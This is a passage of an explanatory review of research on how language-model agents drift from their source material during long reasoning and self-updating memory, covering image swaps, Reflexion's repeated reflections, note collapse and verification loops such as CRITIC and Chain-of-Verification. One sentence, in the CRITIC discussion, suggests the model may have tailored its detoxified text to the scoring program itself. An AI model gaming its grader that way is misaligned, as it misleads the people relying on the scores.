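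The sentence is the more revealing intervention because it contains no information about the picture, so any improvement must come from how the model used what was already in its prompt. But a 1.5% gain from repeating the image is too small to support the paper's claim that visual forgetting is the fundamental cause holding these models back.

Sun and colleagues report larger gains from training a model to look again. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on long chains of thought and repeated the image halfway through, either in the training examples, when the model answered questions, or both. The scores are averages over three mathematical benchmarks:

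| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought | 38.3 |
| Image repeated in training only | 41.4 |
| Image repeated in use only | 41.0 |
| Image repeated in both | 43.2 |

Repeating the image in both stages raised the score 4.9 points above ordinary fine-tuning. This gain can't be attributed to the second copy alone, because the software also added a sentence pointing to the image, and the model wrote a new description of it during training. A heavily compressed copy worked as well as a full one, which suggests that the benefit on these problems did not come from fine visual detail.

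A second look doesn't always help. *ReGround* finds that how much it helps depends on how well the model diagnoses what went wrong, and *Remember-R1* (2026) warns that repeated looks use more computation and can break up the reasoning.

#### Swapping the picture

A model that says it is checking the image may only be repeating itself. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tests this by replacing the image after the model has reasoned about it. The researchers recompute the whole prompt so that the new image is fully available, then prompt the model to take a second look.

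The source, a new image, was now in the prompt but contradicted what the model had written. The more of its earlier reasoning the prompt included, the worse the model performed and the less it benefited from the image. Performance fell most sharply in models trained to think at length.

This seems to conflict with the running-totals experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where thinking protected models from their past answers. The difference may be that the software in that experiment deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, while the image test left it in the prompt. Thinking may therefore help a model ignore a wrong answer but not a long argument for one.

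*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses a finer version of the swap. It replaces only the model's stored representation of the image and keeps the representations of the text, which the model computed while the original image was present. As a control, the researchers swapped an image for itself and got identical output. The method can distinguish between information the model takes from the image as it writes and image information already contained in the text representations.

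### Weaker recall after reasoning training

Training may also make a model worse at finding facts in a long text. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, in which most layers compress earlier text into a running summary and only a few can attend to every earlier token. They fine-tuned these models on written chains of thought, then gave them needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find one fact hidden in a long document.

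Zhou and colleagues traced the damage to two sets of numbers in those few layers, the query and key weights, which determine which earlier tokens receive attention. They restored these weights to their values before fine-tuning and left the rest of the model alone. The table shows recall on the two harder versions of the test:

| Model and training material | Test and length in tokens | Before | After fine-tuning | After restoring weights |
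|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, mathematics | Version 2, 64,000 | 91.0% | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| HypeNet-2B, mathematics | Version 3, 128,000 | 30.4% | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| HypeNet-5B, mathematics | Version 3, 256,000 | 75.2% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| HypeNet-9B, mathematics | Version 2, 256,000 | 67.2% | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| HypeNet-5B, broader reasoning data | Version 3, 256,000 | 75.2% | 91.4% | 79.4% |

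In the last row, by contrast, fine-tuning improved recall and restoring the old weights reduced it. The paper's text describes this as a recovery from 75.2% to 79.4%, but 75.2% was the score before fine-tuning. But the losses were large in several other cases, and ordinary instruction training without chains of thought did not cause them. On version 2 of the test, that training raised HypeNet-9B's recall at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 78.4%.

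These tests measured recall after a certain kind of training, which is different from forgetting a source during a single answer. The models were also small and relied on a few layers for long-distance recall. A model with full attention in every layer might lose much less.

### What could cause the neglect

The simplest candidate is that attention spreads over more text. If e_s is the score of an earlier token s, its weight is

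A_s = exp(e_s) / Σ_u exp(e_u),

where the sum covers every token so far. Suppose every token has the same score and the pump report takes up 1,500 tokens. After another 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the report gets half the attention, and after 13,500 it gets a tenth. The model's preference for the report hasn't changed, but it has more competition.

Dilution alone would leave an image with a substantial share of attention until the reasoning became many times longer than the image, so a fall to almost nothing suggests that the image's attention scores drop as well. The causal evidence for dilution is weak. Small models got worse with a long, error-free history, but a longer prompt changes more than the spread of attention. In the video study, repeating the key frame kept attention to it higher, but the researchers summed the attention to both copies, and two copies would get more than one even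 if the model treated each as before.

Models may also favour nearby text. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on chains of thought encourages this, because each step mostly depends on the one before. Under that assumption, they prove that the training signal for attending to a token τ places back is at most C′e^(−τ/W), where C′ and W are constants, so the bound shrinks exponentially with distance. The restored weights give this account some causal support, since changing them changed recall while the text stayed the same. Restoring the value weights instead did not bring recall back. But this evidence covers only hybrid models, and the exception in the table shows that reasoning data doesn't always have this effect.

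The third candidate, consistency with earlier statements, has the best causal support. Researchers planted errors in running totals and in a counter, and swapped the images that finished reasoning was based on. Each time, the model's earlier text influenced what it wrote next and made it less accurate. It is still unclear what happens inside the model. Serval points out that a model might treat the last value as authoritative, apply a rule of adding one to it, or continue a pattern, and all three would produce the same wrong count.

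## What happens to reflections once they are stored and reused?

A Reflexion agent reads its own earlier text by design. Each reflection can stay in the prompt for several trials, so a mistaken one may mislead the agent more than once and may also influence the next reflection. Many newer agents keep their notes across hundreds of tasks, so an error can mislead them for much longer.

### Reflections that stop changing

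Shinn and colleagues published their run logs with their code, and Dixit and colleagues searched those logs for agents that kept writing the same reflection. In the ALFWorld run they examined, GPT-3.5 had up to 15 trials in each of 134 household environments. It failed at least once in 50 of them, and so wrote at least one reflection in each of those 50.

Their measure is the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR). For an agent that wrote n reflections on one task,

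RRR = (number of later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (n − 1).

A reflection counts as a near copy if a standard text-comparison program scores its similarity to an earlier one at 0.85 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-copy rate is the share of reflections after the first that are near copies. For example, an agent that writes five reflections, three of them near copies, has a rate of 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen if this rate is at least 0.5.

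By this definition, 16 of the 50 environments had frozen memories. Agents needed an average of 7.6 trials to solve these tasks, compared with 1.5 for the rest, and the rank correlation between repetition and the number of trials was 0.808. (The paper seems to count failed trials. Its counts for the 16 frozen environments add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections.)

Part of that correlation follows from the definition. An agent that succeeds on its second trial has written only one reflection, so it cannot have repeated one. The other 34 environments averaged 1.5 reflections, so about half or more of them must have had only one.

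The prompt may also make repetition more likely. In the code that Shinn and colleagues released, the model sees its last three plans when it writes a new one. It may copy a failed plan, which can then stay in the prompt after the original has dropped out.

### A mug remembered as a tomato

In one case reported by Dixit and colleagues, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation gave the correct task at the start of every trial, so the agent's prompt contained both that task and notes about a different one.

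Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation, a term from psychology for mistaking something one has made up for something one has observed. They count a reflection as confabulated if it doesn't name the task's object. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen environments named the right object, and in some environments the reflections also got the destination wrong.

If the finding is correct, re-injection alone can fail. The model that wrote the notes had already read the record of each failed trial, which included the correct task.

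However, the test is crude. It would count "I should have searched the drawers first" as confabulated even if it were true, and it would pass a reflection that named the mug but misdiagnosed everything else.

The count of zero out of 121 also needs checking against the logs. Dixit and colleagues used only the text of the reflections and the names of the directories that hold the simulation files, and they identified the right object from those names. Reflexion's code stores each memory under its environment's number. If the same number referred to different environments in the old logs and the directory list, accurate notes about a tomato task would look like false notes about a mug task. There's no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but comparing the reflections with the task statements in the logs would show whether it happened.

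### What happened without the reflections

To find out whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 on the 16 frozen environments, wiping its memory before every trial. It solved two, both of which involved examining an object under a desk lamp. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten-trial limit, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that those tasks were too hard for the model with or without memory.

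The paper reports that the two successes took one trial each, compared with seven and eight in the original logs. If "one trial" means the first trial, the result is no evidence about memory, because a Reflexion agent has no reflections to read at that point either. The paper's other totals suggest it means one failure followed by a success. Even then, the evidence that reflections caused harm comes from two tasks, and from comparing new runs with old logs instead of running both versions side by side.

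The paper also states that ordinary Reflexion solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials. But its table lists how many trials each task took in the original logs, and 12 of the 16 numbers are below ten, with one as low as two. If these numbers are right, the original agents solved most of the tasks despite their frozen notes, and the new agents without memory did worse. A mix-up in the task numbering could explain this too, since the new runs would then have used different tasks, and so could a change in the model or its settings.

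### Two attempts at a repair

Dixit and colleagues tried two ways to improve the reflections. In the first, the model had to quote the failed action and the simulation's response, give the cause in one sentence, and write a plan that named exact objects. In the second, a program searched the record of the trial for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the reflection prompt so that the model didn't have to find them.

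| Agent | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate | Tasks solved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original logs | 0 of 121 | 0.64 | 0 according to the paper, 12 by its trial counts |
| GPT-3.5, memory wiped | None written | None | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, structured reflection | Not reported | Not reported | 2 |
| GPT-3.5, extracted failures | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflection | 142 of 142 (100%) | 0.53 | 2 |

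An agent solved a task that involved looking at a mug under a desk lamp only when it was given the extracted failures. In its early trials, it had followed a search route that didn't fit the room. Once the prompt showed that an action had no effect, the agent looked for another lamp and finished in 33 steps.

The rise from 0% to 86% doesn't measure whether the diagnoses improved. The new prompt begins with the task statement, which the program copies from the log, and tells the model to name the exact objects, so the model could name the right object by copying it. Repeating the task when the model writes a note may still be a good idea, since a false note can influence several later trials.

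GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time but solved only two tasks, so remembering the task was evidently not the main difficulty. It wrote reflections as numbered lists, and in one environment it then entered parts of its plan as commands for nine trials in a row. With extracted failures in its prompt, it wrote "check shelf 1 for book" in a simulation that accepts only commands such as "go to shelf 1".

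The same repair had mixed results in programming, where it added the failed test and the type of error to the prompt. Dixit and colleagues found four HumanEval problems on which the agent's reflections stopped changing. On one, the agent wrote nine times that its program failed to update the bounds of a search, but never identified the input that caused the failure.

The agent solved two of the four problems before the repair and two after it, but only one problem was in both pairs. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems at the first attempt after the repair and wrote no reflections on them, which counted as zero repetition. On the two problems where it wrote reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

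### Whether vague feedback is to blame

Dixit and colleagues blame frozen memory on pass-or-fail feedback, which leaves the agent to guess what went wrong and store that guess as a note. They report frozen memory in 32% of the ALFWorld environments, 82% of the WebShop tasks and 46% of the HotPotQA questions, but only 17% of the programming problems, where a failed test shows which result was wrong.

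The explanation is plausible, but these figures support it only weakly. The programming rate is four problems out of 23, and the benchmarks differ in much more than their feedback. The HotPotQA figure also measures something different, the share of questions the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, whether or not it repeated its reflections.

The paper also makes a mistaken comparison between correction and repetition rates. It reports that agents corrected 5.9% of their wrong HotPotQA answers from one trial to the next, and contrasts this with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop, but those two figures are repetition rates, where higher is worse.

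The WebShop reflections themselves are better evidence. In the frozen memories, 121 of 218 reflections recorded a symptom, such as clicking on the wrong item, but not which size, colour or price requirement the item failed to meet, so an agent reading them could do little except try again.

### When a model rewrites all its notes

Reflexion adds a new note and drops the oldest. Other agents keep a single, growing document of advice, which a model rewrites in full after each task. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one such method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email and file storage.

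| | Length of the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 0 tokens | 63.7% |
| After step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| After step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In a single rewrite, the model cut its notes by more than 99%, which the paper calls context collapse. The model that rewrites the notes sees the old version but not the earlier tasks the advice came from, so once a rewrite drops a piece of advice, the agent has to learn it again from a new task.

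With only 122 tokens of notes left, the agent did 6.6 points worse than an agent with none, so the notes may have been misleading as well as short. This single episode on one benchmark doesn't show how often such collapses happen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also describe a slower version of the problem, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation turns detailed instructions into generic ones. In earlier research on generating software tests, the instructions kept converging on little more than a request to make sure the program behaves as expected.

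#### Small additions instead of rewrites

The proposed remedy, ACE, stores advice as separate bullet points, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, one call to the model extracts lessons, and another turns them into a few new or changed bullet points. An ordinary program then merges these into the list. Because no model rewrites the full document, a single step can't wipe it out. Another program compares the bullet points by meaning and removes duplicates, either after each update or when the list outgrows the context window.

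ACE outperformed the other methods in the paper by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones, and it took 86.9% less time to update its notes. On AppWorld, it improved accuracy by up to 17.1% without correct answers, using only the results of running the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues credit part of the gain to the separate step for extracting lessons and to repeated passes over the same tasks, so small additions don't account for all of it.

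Adding notes one at a time preserves mistakes as reliably as good advice. The counters are meant to expose bad notes, but the agent decides which notes were helpful. An agent that believed its notes about the tomato might well mark them as helpful.

### Advice that gets worse with more experience

Notes can also deteriorate gradually. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems, including ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. The notes usually helped at first, then became less useful as the model kept updating them. On WebShop, one system's success rate was 64% with notes drawn from 8 examples but 20% with notes drawn from 128, the same as an agent without notes.

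In their cleanest test, GPT-5.4 wrote notes about 19 puzzles that it could already solve without any. Each puzzle asks the solver to work out the rule that turns one pattern of coloured squares into another. The model received the correct solution to each puzzle as it wrote, so it had no failed attempts to misinterpret. After ten rounds of updating the notes puzzle by puzzle, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every one, even after 50 rounds. (The paper's abstract reports that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the main text makes clear that roughly this share is what it got right.)

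The drop from 100% somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. They repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least once without notes. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the decline of nearly 17 points between the first round and the tenth.

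#### What did the damage

Zhang, Lin and colleagues then restricted what the model could read or do when it updated its notes. They used GPT-5.4 again and made it process the same puzzles in the same order:

| What happens at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| The model reads its old notes and can rewrite them | 43.2% |
| It reads its old notes but can only add new ones | 50.0% |
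| It can add and delete notes but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It adds new notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The software keeps the raw records, with no notes | 76.6% |

Self-conditioning seems to have done more damage than rewriting, which the paper names as the most damaging single step. The model wrote worse notes when it could read its earlier ones. Forbidding rewrites recovered 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes as well recovered another 20. The split between the two causes may depend on the order of these changes, because nobody tested hidden notes with rewriting allowed. Even the best notes scored 6.6 points below the raw records, so some useful detail was lost when the model first summarised them.

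The old notes may do harm because they merge cases that should be kept separate. When the researchers forced the model to summarise at every step, it often combined puzzles of different types into one lesson. In ALFWorld, notes about one type of task lost the conditions under which they applied and then misled the agent on a similar task. In WebShop, deleting one stored procedure improved results because the procedure had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of products instead of buying one.

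Sheer length was not the cause. When the researchers padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points.

The decline also occurred with stronger models. A programming agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own notes improved at first with all four models tested, then got worse. With GPT-5.5, it scored 78% without notes, 80% at its best and 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 40%, 58% and 48%, so the notes still helped at the end. Measuring from the best score exaggerates the decline, because a score that fluctuates will usually end below its highest point. But with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the final score was ten points below even the score without notes.

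In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of the tasks without memory, 58% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its memory in full, and 79% with ACE, which makes small additions. It completed 90% with the raw records of past trials in its prompt. This ordering was common but not universal. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with ACE, at 74%, compared with 66% for the full set of raw records. ACE scored 60% when it also had the correct solutions, so some of these differences are probably noise.

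### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Suppose an agent in a simulated house stores the lesson that it should always look in the fridge first. Its next twenty trials begin at the fridge, and some of them succeed for other reasons. If a developer deletes the lesson and the model then draws new lessons from the records of those trials, it may again conclude that it should look in the fridge first.

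Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their direct evidence is limited. They flagged lessons that correlated with lower success on later tasks, and found that these lessons were associated with further flagged lessons. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause and effect. Difficult tasks, for instance, could produce both poor lessons and poor results.

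Their comparison of different kinds of memory is more informative. They used three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. After ten rounds of practice, the agents attempted new tasks with their memories fixed. These are the average success rates over the nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
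| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and raw records | 49.3% |
| Reflections (Reflexion) | 52.9% |
| Raw records | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with advice written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Stored lessons can help. Agents with lessons beat agents without memory in all nine combinations, and so did Reflexion, though in one case by only 0.3 points. Reflexion gained 7 to 12 points on WebShop, where the original experiment found no benefit. But lessons sometimes did serious harm. ExpeL's general insights lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate in ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%.

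On average, agents did better with raw records alone than with lessons, and adding lessons to the records usually made the results worse. In the last version in the table, the agent consults its records before each task, writes advice if past results suggest it will help, and deletes the advice afterwards. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also had the agent keep the advice, with nothing else changed, and success fell in all four cases they tried. Llama-4-Scout's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, while that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

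The advantage over raw records depended on a setting that controls how quickly the agent discounts older results, so it is less secure than it appears from the averages. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 54.0% of the WebShop tasks with the chosen value. With three other values, it completed between 44.7% and 48.7%, below the 50.7% it completed with raw records alone.

Raw records can also mislead an agent, because something that was true when it was stored can become false. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with long-term memory, includes a manual analysis of 75 wrong answers, in which agents often retrieved a user's old preferences and failed to apply recent changes, or found only some of the entries they needed. For example, an assistant might recommend another historical biography to someone who no longer likes them. The old entry would be an exact record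 of what the user once said, so checking it against the original conversation would reveal no error unless the assistant also looked for anything the user had said later.

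## Which designs keep a loop tied to its source?

For a source as short as the two-page pump report, the simplest safeguard is to put the whole report in every prompt. The model can still overlook or contradict it, so researchers have also changed other parts of the loop, such as how the model checks an answer and how much of its own text it sees while checking.

### Checking an answer with a tool

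Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had models consult an outside tool before revising an answer. For an input x, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a first answer, y₀.
2. It checks the current answer yᵢ with the tool and writes a critique cᵢ, which includes the tool's output.
3. If the critique indicates that yᵢ is correct, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the model writes yᵢ₊₁ from x, yᵢ and cᵢ, and the loop goes back to step 2.

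The loop keeps the question in the prompt throughout, and each check can add new information. But when the loop reaches its limit on rounds, it returns the last revision without checking it. A stricter loop would keep the old answer until a new one passed the check.

For factual questions, the tool searched Google and returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program and the tool ran it. Gou and colleagues also tested a version in which the model had to find errors without the tool. The table gives ChatGPT's results. F1 gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the correct one.

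| Task | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions (F1) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions (F1) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotPotQA, factual questions (F1) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8k, school mathematics (accuracy) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP, arithmetic problems (accuracy) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP, problems with tables (accuracy) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |

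Revision raised scores on the factual questions by an average of 7.7 points with the search engine and 2.3 without it. In mathematics, the gains were 7.0 points with the interpreter and 5.5 without it. The paper calls external feedback crucial, but the factual results support that claim much better than the mathematics results do. A search can supply a missing fact, whereas the interpreter only runs the program the model wrote.

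An older model, text-davinci-003, fell from 84.0% to 80.7% on SVAMP whether or not it used the interpreter. In a third task, making text less toxic, the tool cut the share of prompts that led ChatGPT to write something toxic from 19.2% to 4.0%. But the same program scored toxicity during both revision and the final test, so the model may partly have tailored its text to that program.

ChatGPT scored an average of 8.2 points higher on factual questions when it answered first and then searched than when it searched as it went along, as in ReAct. Answering first may help by giving the search a specific claim to test, though the extra rounds of revision could also explain some of the gap.

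Tayal and colleagues point out that tools move the loop's weak point to diagnosis, because the model can misjudge what caused an error even when the tool reports it accurately. Tools also add delay, require infrastructure, and help only where answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning can train models to make better use of tool feedback.

The tool also has to check the right source. If a draft about the pump blames poor lubrication, a web search would find plenty of pages confirming that bearings fail without grease, and the model might keep the claim with more confidence. Only a tool that opens the service log could refute it. CRITIC's scores measure whether answers are correct, so they are weak evidence of whether an answer is based on a particular document.

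### Checking without the draft in view

Hiding text from the model can also improve a loop. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, with no search engine or supporting documents, so the model had only its training to draw on. The model writes a draft, lists questions to check the draft's claims, answers them, and uses the answers to rewrite the draft.

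In one example, ChatGPT lists politicians born in New York and includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

The versions of the method differ in what the prompt contains when the model answers the check questions. The joint version includes the draft. The two-step version leaves out the draft but puts all the questions in one prompt, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt. A further version adds another prompt, in which the model checks whether each answer agrees with the draft.

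These results are for Llama 65B. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct. The FActScores are percentages, and a fact-checking program judged the claims.

| Version | People by job and birthplace, precision | Wikipedia categories, precision | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint, draft in view | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step, draft hidden | 0.36 | 0.21 | Not tested |
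| Factored, draft hidden | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft improved all three results, although the two list tasks had only 56 and 55 questions. For biographies, it raised the joint version's score by only 2.9 points, while explicitly comparing the answers with the draft added another 7.7. Asking good questions in isolation is evidently not enough if the model then overlooks a conflict between the two.

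The biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 claims to 12.3, and most of the lost claims were errors. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported claims before and 8.8 after, while unsupported claims fell from 7.3 to 3.5. The lists lost a larger share of their correct content. In the two-step version, the average number of correct people per answer fell from 0.59 to 0.38, so over a third of the correct names were lost along with the wrong ones.

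#### Why hiding text can help

Only about 17% of the names in the model's first lists of people were correct, yet it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The check questions were easier, since they asked where a person was born rather than who was born in a given city. Still, the results show that the model often knew enough to reject its own answer.

A draft in the prompt can stop the model from using what it knows, because the model tends to repeat what it has just written. Suppose a draft makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and the model answers a separate question about each claim correctly 90% of the time. If its new errors are unrelated to the old ones, its answers will contradict at least 18 of the wrong claims. If the model can see the draft and copies from it half the time, its answers will contradict only about half as many, even though it has the same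 knowledge.

The independent answers will also contradict eight of the 80 correct claims, so a loop that deleted every disputed claim would lose those eight. That is a reason to compare the two versions carefully before changing anything.

The wording of the questions matters too. On the Wikipedia categories, factored checking reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions but 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question puts part of the draft back in the prompt, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the statement in such a question whether or not it was true.

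More recent experiments had similar results without check questions. GPT-5.4 wrote more useful notes when the software hid its earlier ones, and vision-language models made better use of a replaced image when the prompt contained less of their earlier reasoning. Hiding earlier text therefore seems most useful when the source or the knowledge is available to the model but contradicts what it wrote before.

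Chain-of-Verification can't make up for missing evidence. In the biography test, PerplexityAI, which retrieves documents, scored 61.6 overall, well below the best version of Chain-of-Verification, but it did better on very rare facts. The two systems used different models, so this isn't a clean comparison. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering, and proposes combining the method with retrieval.

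The factored version also requires many model calls. A biography with 12 claims and one question for each would need one call for the draft, one for the questions, 12 for the answers, 12 for the comparisons and one for the final text, or 27 in all. The software can run most of them in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the amount of computation.

### Restating the question and carrying little else

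Long chains of thought raise a different problem, since the model's own text can grow until it no longer fits in the context window. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, divide the reasoning into chunks. At the end of each one, the software clears the context and builds a new prompt,

xₗ = q ⊕ (last m tokens of yₗ₋₁),

where q is the original question, yₗ₋₁ is the text of the previous chunk, and ⊕ joins them. In the main experiment, each chunk had room for about 8,000 tokens, and the last 4,000 carried over. After five chunks, the model had written up to 24,000 tokens without ever having them all in view. (The software also kept the first hundred tokens of reasoning, in case they contained a plan.)

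Every prompt in this loop includes the full question, but older reasoning survives only if the model repeats it near the end of a chunk. By contrast, the method of Yang and colleagues discards the original question.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained a small version of DeepSeek-R1 this way and compared it with the same model trained on single chains of up to 24,000 tokens. The chunked model scored higher on three mathematics competitions and about the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming. A model trained on single chains of only 8,000 tokens did 5.5% worse than the chunked model, so the extra reasoning helped even though the model had only part of it in context at a time.

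Two larger models could work in chunks without special training. With chunks of about 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 of the science questions, compared with 159 in one long chain, and Qwen3 30B solved 138 either way. With 8,000-token chunks, both models did worse than with a single chain, probably because too little of their reasoning carried over.

Chunks save computation because the number of operations in attention grows with the square of the text's length. If reasoning becomes S times as long, that number grows by a factor of S² for a single chain but only S for a sequence of fixed-size chunks. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model to think for about 96,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 processor with single chains and 7 months with chunks. For short reasoning the advantage is small or absent, since the model has to process the carried-over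 text again in each chunk.

Crosswords were chosen as a task where chunking might fail, because the model has to remember the words it has already filled in. Performance with chunking was similar to that of a single chain on 7 × 7 grids but declined on 14 × 14 grids. The larger grid and its entries may not fit in the text carried from one chunk to the next.

None of these tasks included a long source document. The questions were much shorter than a chunk, so repeating them in each one took almost no space. Aghajohari and colleagues say that discarding earlier text "could never work" for finding information across a long context. The pump report is short enough to repeat in every chunk, but a waterworks' whole archive would not fit.

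*InftyThink* (2025) carries forward a short summary of the previous segment instead of its last tokens, and *InftyThink+* (2026) adds reinforcement learning. A summary can preserve a result from much earlier in the reasoning, but the model may paraphrase it wrongly. Carrying the last tokens avoids paraphrasing errors but keeps only what the model wrote recently. Either approach can work when the question supplies all the facts and the carried text only has to record progress.

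#### When the source is too long to repeat

Some agents read a long document in parts and update their notes after each one. In *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025), the agent receives the question with every part. It can also search all its earlier notes, including those it has since rewritten, for words that match a query. This can recover a fact that a later update dropped.

But the agent is searching its own notes, not the document. Suppose page 12 of a long waterworks file mentions that a crew fitted a temporary bearing, and only page 300 makes clear why that matters. If the agent didn't note the bearing when it read page 12, it can't find it by searching its notes later.

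*MemReread* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of such agents. It adds that when a search fails partway through a document, the agent can't reliably tell whether it has overwritten the fact, hasn't reached it yet, or is looking for something the document doesn't contain. A query based on the wrong guess may fill the notes with irrelevant material. The paper proposes rereading the document with the notes as a guide.

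Searching the original text instead of the notes would avoid some of these losses, but the software would have to store the whole document. *MemReread* also points out that such searches work less well when the evidence is scattered across several parts of the document. Processing those parts together also takes a lot of computation at once.

### Notes that point to their evidence

An agent that keeps notes for weeks may need to trace them back to the evidence behind them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a design called reflection grounding, which requires the agent to cite specific past events for every reflection. For example, the agent might have to cite three occasions when a service failed in order to write that the service is unreliable.

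Requiring citations should discourage the agent from drawing broad conclusions without evidence, and it gives people a record they can check. It also addresses what Du calls self-reinforcing error. If an agent wrongly concludes that a command never works, it will stop using the command and never discover the mistake. A citation would at least show that the conclusion rested on, say, one failure during a power cut.

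Du acknowledges that the cited events may be unrepresentative and gives no measurements of how much the requirement helps. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence occurs in the record, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

Citations are useful only if the original records survive, so Du recommends a separate store that keeps them complete. He also writes in the same survey that storing every interaction word for word is almost always wrong, because greetings and repetitions make searches less precise. A system could follow both recommendations by archiving everything but indexing only the useful parts for everyday searches.

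Raw records can also be easier to find than notes about them. *Memory Tax* (2026) collects cases in which a memory system kept the evidence but ranked it lower in search results than the original conversation. Sometimes the system split one statement into several notes and ranked a necessary one far down the list. In other cases it put the statement in the middle of a long profile, or reworded it so that it no longer matched the query well.

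Links between notes and sources are especially useful when a source changes. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) examines whether an agent should then repair its notes or reread the current evidence. In one test, the researchers revoked a document, and the systems had to stop listing a drug whose listing depended on it. After the document and everything derived from it were removed, no system listed a revoked drug in 288 uses. The researchers acknowledge that this result is nearly automatic, but the removal is possible only if the software tracks which notes came from which document.

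The paper measures accuracy after the source changes, how much still-valid information the system keeps, and the total resources needed to create, repair and use the notes. Rereading the source avoids repairs but uses resources every time. Notes therefore make the most sense when an agent consults the same source often and the source seldom changes.

### A check for the pump report

A developer could combine several of these designs for the two-page report. Suppose the latest draft blames the crew for poor lubrication. The loop might work like this:

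1. The model reads the report and the draft, and writes four open questions, such as "What does the service log record about lubrication?"
2. It answers each question in a fresh prompt that contains the report but not the draft, and quotes the sentence it relies on.
3. A program confirms that each quotation occurs in the report.
4. In a separate prompt for each question, the model compares its answer with the draft.
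5. It rewrites the draft with the report, the comparisons and the quotations in view.

The question about lubrication should lead the model to the service log, and the comparison should then show that the log conflicts with the draft. If the model can't see the draft at the second step, it is less likely to read the log as support for what it has already written. The quotations also let the manager trace the final diagnosis back to the report in a minute or two.

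This check takes ten calls, six of which include the report. Those six use about 9,000 tokens of source text, compared with 1,500 for a single pass. At the same number of tokens per page, a 100-page source would take 75,000 tokens per reading and 450,000 for the whole check. A developer would probably retrieve a few passages instead and risk missing the important one.

### Where rereading fails

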